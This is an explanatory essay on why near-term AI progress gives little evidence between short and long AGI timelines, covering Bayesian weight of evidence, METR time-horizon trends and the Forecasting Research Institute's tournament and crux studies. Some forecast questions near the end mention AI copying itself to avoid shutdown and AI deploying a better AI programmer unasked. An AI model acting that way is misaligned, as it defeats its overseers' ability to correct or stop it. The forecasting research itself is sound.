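# Why near-term AI progress does little to separate short from long AGI timelines

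## How much an observation can separate two forecasts of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Researchers' predictions of when it will arrive range from the next year or two to late this century or never. A person's *timeline* is their probability distribution over arrival dates, meaning the probability they assign to each year and to AGI never arriving. Most people quote only the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. In a short timeline, most of the probability falls within about ten years, while in a long one most of it falls later.

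Part of the disagreement is over definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American policy research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But the report also finds that people who share a definition, a training and an employer, and who look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were such a pair when they compared their views in March 2025 on the podcast of Epoch AI, the research group where they both worked. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for several years running, Erdil gave a median of about 35 years and Barnett gave one of 10 to 15 years.

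Waiting two or three years to see how fast AI improves can settle a dispute about AGI timelines only if the two views imply different things about those years, and often they don't. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for instance, groups far apart on the long-run danger from AI (a different question from when AGI will arrive) made similar near-term forecasts.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

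Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that an observation warrants. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds between two hypotheses before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

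Suppose a new model is being tested on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. The probability that it passes some mark within the year is 0.8 if the short-timeline view is right and 0.7 if the long-timeline view is right. If it passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, so even odds become 8:7, and the probability of the short view rises from 50% to 53%. People who began further apart stay apart: someone at 80% for the short view moves to 82%, and someone at 20% moves to 22%. Both can correctly say that the short view predicted the result, although the long view predicted it too.

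Statisticians often take logarithms of likelihood ratios so that they can add instead of multiply. In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), I. J. Good calls the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. Adding it to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. One bit turns even odds into 2:1, two bits turn them into 4:1, and three into 8:1. Good's example is a die that may be loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die as with a fair one, so each six adds one bit in favor of loading. Any other number is 4/5 as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts about a third of a bit.

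The benchmark result has a likelihood ratio of 8:7, which provides 0.19 bits of evidence, or a little over half a deciban. Alan Turing named the deciban, which is a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, or roughly a third of a bit. Good describes it as about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive. Going from even odds to 95% confidence in the short view would take 22 such results, all favouring that view and all independent, which benchmark results seldom are.

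A missed mark would have been stronger evidence. The probability of a miss is 0.2 under the short view and 0.3 under the long one, a ratio of 2:3, or 0.58 bits in favor of the long view. In general, when both sides expect something, its failure to happen is more informative than its happening, but also less likely. Averaging over both outcomes gives what Good calls the expected weight of evidence. Good credits Turing with observing that evidence, on average, never favors a false hypothesis over the true one, so looking at more evidence should help in expectation. In the benchmark case, the expected weight of evidence for the true view is about 0.04 bits, whichever view is true.

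No probability exceeds 1, so an event with probability *p* under the long view can favour the short view by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If an event is 70% likely under the long view, its occurrence provides at most about half a bit of evidence for the short view, however confidently its holders predicted it.

Intelligence analysts call evidence with a large likelihood ratio *diagnostic*. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that began as articles for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) compares most evidence to a patient's high temperature, which is a good sign that the patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness it is. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives a made-up example about whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate gets no weight, because he might well have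 made it either way. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents get some weight, because they are more likely if an attack is coming. Heuer advises taking one item of evidence at a time and asking how probable it is under each hypothesis. The usual habit is to collect whatever fits a favourite hypothesis, but a great deal of evidence nearly always fits.

Rapid AI progress is good evidence that the field is advancing. Whether it favors AGI in 2030 over AGI in 2050 depends on what people who expect AGI in 2050 thought would happen in the meantime.

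### Why rival views share a near term

Forecasters with short and long timelines often expected the same trend to continue. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates the length of software task that each new AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reproduced METR's plot of these estimates, which ran to May 2026 and still showed exponential growth. They also remark that researchers who have all seen the plot disagree wildly. Some expect AI to transform the world within a few years, while others expect it to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did.

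A simple calculation shows how both can live with one curve. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes exponential growth of a capability *A* as

dA/dt = kA

and growth that levels off at a ceiling *K* as

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The extra term is tiny while *A* is far below *K*. If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's level, the levelling curve has grown 31-fold by the time the exponential has grown 32-fold. That takes five doublings, or about three years at METR's original pace of one every seven months. Over those three years the two forecasts differ by at most about 3%, well within the noise of any AI benchmark. After ten doublings, or nearly six years, the exponential has reached 1,024 times the starting level and the levelling curve 506 times.

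In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's measurements up to November 2025 and put its inflection point, after which gains shrink, in June 2025. They added that continued exponential growth was also plausible and that the data alone could not rule out either. Growth continued in early 2026, which is evidence against their particular curve but very little evidence against an S-curve with a higher ceiling, and one can always propose a higher ceiling.

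The same trouble affects the opposite forecast, that AI will soon speed up its own development and race away. Ord considers growth of the form dA/dt = f(A), where *f* describes how fast AI of a given capability improves itself. Capability goes to infinity in finite time only if the total time needed to climb through every level, the integral of 1/f(A) from today's level upwards, is finite. That depends on *f* at levels nobody has reached. Two versions of *f* can agree exactly over the whole range observed so far and part company above it, one leading to an explosion and the other to ordinary exponential growth. (Ord doesn't expect anything to reach infinity. The question is whether such a model fits for long enough to matter.)

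Some forecasters think of AI progress more as a series of steps than as a curve. In April 2025 Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI, discussed their long timelines on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Besiroglu counted a few large "unlocks" over the previous decade, about one every three years: complex games, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. Several more might still be missing, such as coherence over very long tasks, real autonomy, and a human-level understanding of images and sound. If one unlock remains, that pace puts AGI about three years off. If six remain, AGI is eighteen years off, and probably more, because the earlier unlocks came while computing power was growing enormously, and Besiroglu thinks that growth can continue for only another three or four orders of magnitude. But both counts imply roughly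 one unlock over the next three years.

Patel argued for a low count of unlocks. Training models to reason had taken only a small fraction of the computing power already spent on them, and adding autonomy might take just as little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, because years of other work had made it possible, and that autonomy could look equally simple after years of work on it. Both accounts fit everything that had happened by the time of the conversation, and the next unlock would fit both as well.

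People can also expect the same capabilities but disagree about what those capabilities lead to. Erdil and Barnett both thought that AI had made vast progress in mathematics. Erdil thought this mattered little, because mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy and automating their work would leave many other bottlenecks in place. In Erdil's view, most jobs require the ability to plan, adapt and carry out simple tasks competently, which was improving much more slowly. People who think that a datacentre full of brilliant AI researchers would transform the world by itself interpret the same mathematics results quite differently. Barnett, the more bullish of the two, was only 70% to 80% sure that even a cheap AI as good as humans at everything would push economic growth above 30% a year.

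Individual timelines are also wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord examines the published forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and one of the best-known people with a short timeline. The forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on later years. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. Both distributions are wide enough that Kokotajlo's already allows for slow progress in 2027 and Ord's for fast progress.

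### What AGI's absence is worth

The simplest example is the observation that AGI has not arrived by a given date. Every timeline already includes a probability for this, so there is no need to guess how a benchmark relates to when AGI will arrive. The table below uses illustrative probabilities for a short and a long timeline.

| No AGI by the end of | Probability, short view | Probability, long view | Likelihood ratio for the long view | Bits | Probability of the long view, from even odds |
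|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 0.2 | 54% |
| 2030 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 66% |
| 2035 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 77% |

The bits are running totals, so the 1.8 for 2035 includes the 0.2 for 2027, and nearly all of the evidence comes after 2027. At first, both views have most of their probability in later years, so both imply that AGI probably won't have arrived yet. Its absence becomes informative only as we pass through years that have much of the short view's probability but little of the long view's.

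The illustrative numbers are close to published ones. Kokotajlo's distribution leaves 37% for dates after January 2033 and 24% for dates after January 2037, so 0.25 is about right for dates after the end of 2035. For the long view, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, conditional on that, a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, so 15% by 2035 is reasonable. The match is rough because the two sources define AGI differently. The panel's AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and a majority of panellists had to agree that it existed. Kokotajlo's milestone was top-expert performance with no such conditions.

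These published distributions also imply that the absence of AGI would be fairly weak evidence even over decades. Kokotajlo's original distribution sensibly has a long tail, with slightly more than 10% on dates after 2050, and the panel's figures imply about 60%. So a quarter of a century without AGI would favour the panel's distribution by a little under 6:1, or less than 2.6 bits. Someone who started at even odds would still give Kokotajlo's distribution about one chance in seven.

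If AGI arrived before the end of 2027, that would settle the dispute about its date. It would also be evidence about whose distribution was better, favouring the short view by 0.15 to 0.02, or 7.5:1, which is nearly 3 bits from a single event. But on these numbers, someone who gives the two views equal weight thinks there is less than a 9% chance of AGI arriving by then. The case also assumes that people can recognise AGI when they see it. Ord compares the threshold to the edge of a cloud on a mountainside, which is plain from the valley but hard to locate from inside the mist, and points out that an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing AI already qualified. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timing is very unlikely to resolve "until the events are upon us", and the table helps show why.

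### Expected by both sides, or tied to neither

Progress short of AGI could in principle separate the two forecasts better than the continued absence of AGI does. A result in 2027 would separate them early if it were far more probable with AGI three years away than with AGI thirty years away. Two different things can prevent this.

One is that both camps expected the result. Patel asked Erdil how much it would matter if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil, whose median for AI able to do every remote job was 2045, already expected AI to book flights by the end of 2025, and added that nobody's job consists only of booking them. Similarly, Besiroglu put the chance of OpenAI reaching $100 billion in revenue at perhaps 40% and said it would not be a huge update, whereas $500 billion would be. Under the ceiling described earlier, an event he considered 40% likely could favour any rival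 view by at most 2.5:1, about 1.3 bits, and by less if that view also left the event uncertain.

The other obstacle is that even when the camps expect different results and one is proved wrong, neither may have tied the result closely to the date of AGI. In 2023, Erdil thought AI might take twice as long as it did to approach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Erdil admitted the error, but it had almost no effect on Erdil's timeline, because Erdil had never considered mathematics the bottleneck to AGI.

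An observation can favor one forecaster's view of mathematics over another's while barely changing either forecaster's AGI timeline. Suppose an optimist gives a mathematics breakthrough a probability of 0.90 if AGI is coming by 2035 and 0.88 if it is coming later, while a pessimist gives it 0.32 and 0.30. If the breakthrough happens, the optimist made the better forecast about mathematics, having given it nearly three times the pessimist's probability. But the likelihood ratio between early and late AGI is 0.90/0.88 for the optimist and 0.32/0.30 for the pessimist, so neither should move by as much as a tenth of a bit on the date. The pessimist might reasonably start to trust the optimist's judgment more in general, and so give the optimist's timeline some extra weight. How much depends on whether skill at forecasting mathematics carries over to forecasting AGI, which they may also disagree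 about.

In 2023, Erdil supposed that the leading AI companies might take ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. By March 2025, they looked likely to get there in 2028 or 2029. Erdil called this probably the most informative development of the past year, since revenue bears directly on how much economically valuable work AI can do. Erdil's median for AI that could do any remote job had by then fallen from about 40 years to about 30, which is still a long timeline.

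A result can move people further when it is both surprising and closely tied to the larger question. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reported nearly doubling the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a bit below 30%. That raises the odds by a little over one bit, which is six times the shift in the benchmark example above and more than the table gives for AGI's absence through 2030. It also reported expecting much stronger performance than before on very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check, and programming is a large part of AI research. Someone less convinced that progress on such tasks carries over to AI research would have moved less. Erdil raised this objection to METR's tasks in 2025, because they were compact and clearly scored and Erdil did not think real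 AI research looked like that.

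## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results as *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Participants estimated the probability that AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or anything else would cause human extinction or a lesser catastrophe by 2100. The institute also wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade one another. Participants forecast dozens of nearer events too, so readers can check whether people who disagreed about 2100 also disagreed about 2024 or 2030.

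### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists who had made very accurate short-run forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The other 80 were domain experts who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or existential risk in general. Some accounts swap the two numbers, including *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar and Forecasting Research Institute, 2023).

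Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, explained the procedure in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams, and everybody could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams for another round of argument and revision. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants gave written reasons at every stage, more than five million words in total. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which used the forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers.

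The institute paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. Accuracy was harder to reward on the long-run questions, because forecasters would not want to wait until 2100 to be paid and could not be paid at all for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers scored these questions with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say.

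Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more, and a few answered all 45.

Months of argument produced little agreement between the two groups about AI. Superforecasters moved closer to one another on the date of "advanced AI", which the tournament defined by a list of abilities. The standard deviation of their dates fell by 38% over the four stages, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%.

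### Far apart on extinction, close together on nearer questions

The institute also ranked participants by how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, and compared the top third with the bottom third. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 7.5% in the more worried third and 0.01% in the less worried third. But the two groups largely agreed on the 45 shorter-run questions. Karger said there weren't many near-term questions on which their medians were very different.

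Outcomes that both camps thought equally likely provide no evidence for either. Humanity surviving AI until 2100 would also provide little evidence, even though the camps' long-run forecasts differ greatly. The less worried camp gave survival a 99.99% chance and the more worried camp gave it 92.5%, so survival would favour the less worried camp by only 0.11 bits.

Karger suggested two reasons for the near-term agreement. One is that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. The other is that the near-term questions and the risk questions are about different things. A question about spending on computing is narrow and concrete, while extinction risk depends on how AI develops over 50 to 100 years and how regulators respond. The participants' written arguments fit this explanation. The more worried participants expected faster progress, but they also doubted that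 developers would manage to give AI systems human values and expected people to deploy powerful systems anyway. The less worried had more faith in regulation and collective restraint, and in obstacles that would slow AI down.

The agreement on 45 questions is limited evidence, because many of them had nothing to do with AI. The tournament's shorter-run questions also covered energy, weapons and disease, and people who disagree about AI have no particular reason to disagree about the price of hydrogen. The 45 questions were also not all very short-run, since some concerned changes over decades.

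The samples were also small. The questions about when advanced AI or AGI would arrive drew between about 40 and 60 answers each, so if the camps answered in equal proportions, each camp's median came from only about 13 to 20 people. Medians from samples that small can fail to show a real but moderate difference, though they would be unlikely to miss one as large as the difference on extinction.

### Where experts and superforecasters differed

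Participants differ more clearly on AI when grouped by background than when grouped by level of worry. The table compares the median superforecaster with the median AI expert.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | $65 million |
| Year by which AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2050 | 2038 |
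| Year of the first "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same, by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same, by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Global growth above 15% in some year before 2100 | 2.75% | 25% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

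Karger thought the forecasts of AI's abilities were remarkably similar. A twelve-year difference over when AI will write bestsellers is fairly small if both groups expect it by mid-century. The groups disagreed much more about how those abilities would affect the world, and economic growth was one of the sharpest disagreements. They gave nearly identical forecasts, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything.

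However, the growth figure for experts is the median of only five people. Hadshar and the institute compared it with a survey of participants after the tournament, in which 23 AI experts answered the same question. The experts' median was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 3%. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion, so people may have answered it more casually. But the ninefold gap almost disappeared when 18 more experts answered, so it is poor evidence that the two groups deeply disagree.

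The experts' AGI forecasts in the table also come from five people, and that gap narrowed in the survey too. AI experts gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2070, and superforecasters gave 13%. The survey counted as AGI only AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Even so, it is odd that superforecasters gave 13% by 2070 on this definition and 20.5% by 2050 on another. On a third question in the same survey, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, although only about 26% of them had given it at least an even chance by 2070. Superforecasters' answers varied with the wording about as much as the two groups' answers differed.

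### The forecasts against events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The main surprises in AI came from four tests: MATH (problems from mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI achieved a gold-medal performance in July 2025. That achievement was also the subject of a public bet.

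The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The table's last two columns give the ratio of the two forecasts and that ratio in bits.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio in the experts' favour | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
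| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | | |

The experts did better on all four, and each result provides more than one bit of evidence that they were the better forecasters of AI benchmarks. The four results are related, so one can't simply add up the bits. Still, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only one in four. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier forecasting experiment, run by Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. The actual results were far into the upper tail of both groups' forecasts.

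By September 2024, Karger also expected both groups' forecasts of spending on computing for the largest training run to prove too low, and the superforecasters' to be further off. Training GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra had already cost more than either group predicted.

Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

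The results on climate technology may help explain why the experts did better on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and in climate technology their forecasts were less accurate. Some of their success on AI could therefore come from a general tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

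Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which made it slightly more accurate than the no-change rule but no more accurate than trend extrapolation. If a participant's theory about the future of technology had helped much with these questions, that participant should have beaten trend extrapolation. Many of the questions were easy to predict with these rules, though, because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. The rules' overall success therefore doesn't show that they would have predicted the Olympiad result.

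The institute then compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A year earlier, Karger had predicted that the scoring would be inconclusive because the more and less worried forecasters had disagreed so little about the short run. Karger had called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right.

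The accuracy scores behind this finding combine AI with weapons, energy and climate, so a participant who foresaw progress on MATH but was badly wrong about hydrogen could end up with an average score. If the people who were best on the AI questions were unusually worried about AI, or unusually relaxed, a correlation based on all 38 questions could have missed it. Karger's impression from the forecasts was that experts who disagreed about spending on computing didn't disagree much about risk.

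### From extinction risk to AGI dates

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about whether AI would cause extinction by 2100 than about whether AGI would arrive by then. Experts gave an 87% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100, 1.16 times the superforecasters' 74.8%, but their estimate of extinction was 7.9 times as high. For AI to cause extinction, sufficiently powerful AI has to arrive and then kill everyone. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its AGI estimate therefore gives a rough risk of extinction if AGI arrives, which is about 3.4% for experts and 0.5% for superforecasters. Most of the gap comes from different views of what AGI would do, rather than whether it will arrive this century.

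Dividing one median by another is crude, and the experts also expected AGI earlier in the century, which leaves more time for a disaster. But even their forecasts of AGI by 2050 were only 2.2 times the superforecasters'. The more and less worried thirds disagreed much more about extinction, and their expected AGI dates can explain only a small part of that difference. Even if the more worried third had been certain of AGI by 2100 and the less worried third had given it a 10% chance, a 75-fold disagreement about its dangers would remain.

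The near-term agreement between the camps is therefore strong evidence about forecasts of risk but only indirect evidence about timelines. Neither experts nor superforecasters had short timelines, if the cut-off is ten years. The experts' median date for advanced AI was 24 years away and the superforecasters' was 38, even though the tournament's definition was less demanding than AGI. A system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. In January 2023, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. The tournament can't show whether people with views like Samotsvety's would have made the same near-term forecasts as everyone else.

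Comparing the AI experts with the superforecasters comes closer to testing timelines, and it gives less support to the idea that near-term results can't separate the two sides. The experts expected advanced AI 14 years sooner than the superforecasters did, and they gave higher probabilities to all four results that came true. Someone who knew only this might reasonably move a little towards the experts' dates.

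How far to update depends on how closely the participants tied these results to the date of AGI. Erdil hardly connected them. The institute didn't ask about this link in the tournament, though it asked a similar question about risk in its 2023 follow-up study. An expert who knew more about recent mathematical AI could have given the gold medal a higher probability for that reason alone, whatever their view of AGI.

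The two groups' dates for advanced AI also differed less than their medians suggest. The experts' 90% range ran from 2029 to 2100 and the superforecasters' from 2035 to 2120, so most of each range overlaps with the other. Both groups thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 was unlikely, so people in either group who saw it as a step towards AGI had reason to move their dates earlier once it happened. That could leave the gap between the groups about as wide as before.

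### Did the participants know enough about AI?

People who know little about AI may agree about the near term because they all extend the latest trend, whatever they believe about the distant future. Specialists with real theories of AI progress might disagree. Only nine AI experts in the tournament gave a date for advanced AI, and most participants had made their reputations or careers in other fields. The superforecasters' results on the AI questions support this objection.

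Recruitment may also have narrowed the range of views. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts had stayed away to spend their time reducing the risks. About half of the experts who started dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

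More knowledge seems to have been of limited help. The AI experts did better than the superforecasters but still gave the Olympiad result less than one chance in eleven. If Karger's impression of the experts is right, more knowledge also doesn't seem to have led people with different views on risk to make different near-term forecasts. But an impression of a few dozen people, only a handful of whom worked on AI, is not strong evidence. The objection doesn't change the fact that the more and less worried camps in this group agreed, but it makes their agreement a weak guide to what AI researchers with opposed views would have predicted.

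### The questions due in 2030

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. It includes questions on the date of advanced AI, American spending on computing research, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of American output from software and information services. The institute plans to check again whether accurate forecasters have distinctive views about long-run risk, this time over five to eight years.

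The question that bears most directly on timelines is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the AI experts' forecast by 9:1, or 3.2 bits. If he has not, it will favour the superforecasters' by 0.99 to 0.91, or 0.12 bits. Both groups thought the second outcome far more likely, so the expected evidence is less than a fifth of a bit on either group's forecast. If the superforecasters are instead compared with experts from all fields, whose median forecast was 3%, the absence of AGI by 2030 would provide only 0.03 bits. Even if Bostrom has still not affirmed AGI in 2050, the result will favour the superforecasters over the AI experts by 0.795 to 0.54, a little more than half a bit.

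## The 2023 search for near-term questions that would change minds about AI risk

The organisers of the 2022 tournament chose its near-term questions themselves, so they may have missed the ones that mattered. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal account of the tournament, reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. For a follow-up in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who strongly disagreed about AI risk to look together for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would most change the participants' estimates of the danger by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports that one of the best cruxes they found would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

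### Two groups and 250 ideas

The institute recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of them.

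The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the median skeptic gave such a catastrophe a 0.10% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. They argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. Each call paired one skeptic with one concerned participant, who summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions, and then into four more careful ones, some of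 them reworked from earlier questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 and about an hour on each of the four. All but one of the 37 questions were due to resolve by 2030. The exception was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070.

For each question, participants gave the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers used these and each participant's overall forecast of catastrophe to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

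The medians ended at 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. In a closing survey, each side summarized the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

### What an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues measured each question's value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast of catastrophe. They scored forecasts with the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If someone moves from probability *p* to probability *q*, and *q* is right, their average gain in log score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

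D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

VOI averages this gain over the two possible answers. Writing *C* for a yes to the crux question and *U* for the catastrophe:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

In the report's example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and gives a 35% chance to AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. In base-10 logarithms, the information gain is 0.0080 from a yes and 0.0027 from a no, so the question's value of information (VOI) is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or 0.0045. A question that settled whether the catastrophe will happen would have the maximum VOI, which is 0.217 for someone at 20%. Alice's question has 2.08% of that maximum, which matches some of the concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes.

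Alice's VOI is 0.015 bits, much less than the weight of evidence in either answer. A yes, for example, would multiply her odds of catastrophe by 1.56, which is 0.64 bits of evidence. The VOI is smaller because the gain in log score grows roughly with the square of the change in probability, so small changes barely improve the score. If Alice's estimate moved half as far in each direction, the VOI would be only about a quarter as large.

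A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The institute therefore also calculated each question's value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much two people, Alice and Bob, should expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. Their disagreement is what Alice would gain in log score by adopting Bob's forecast if Bob is right, plus what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if Alice is right. Since they may also disagree about how likely a yes is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

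In the report's example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and puts the chance of "AI doom" at 60% whether or not it comes. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance and puts doom at 60% if it comes and 0.4% if it doesn't, which makes his overall estimate of doom 1%. Their disagreement measures 1.28. If AGI comes, Bob's estimate rises to 60%, the same as Alice's, and the disagreement falls to zero. If it doesn't, the disagreement grows to about 1.53. The combined probability of AGI is 50%, so the expected disagreement is about 0.77, and the VOD, which is the expected reduction, is about 0.52. A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, whose answer is expected to increase the disagreement.

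### Which answers would have mattered

The table gives results for ten of the 37 questions. For VOD, the institute paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, for 121 comparisons. All the figures are medians, so the figures in one row may come from different people.

| Yes by 2030 (unless stated) | Chance of yes, concerned | Chance of yes, skeptics | Share of maximum VOI, concerned | Share of maximum VOI, skeptics | Expected cut in disagreement |
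|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0.00% | −1.01% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% | −1.64% |
| AI-controlled robot assembles a detailed model car | 20% | 5% | 0.46% | 0.00% | 2.81% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys a better AI programmer | 10% | 2% | 0.40% | 0.03% | 1.58% |
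| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
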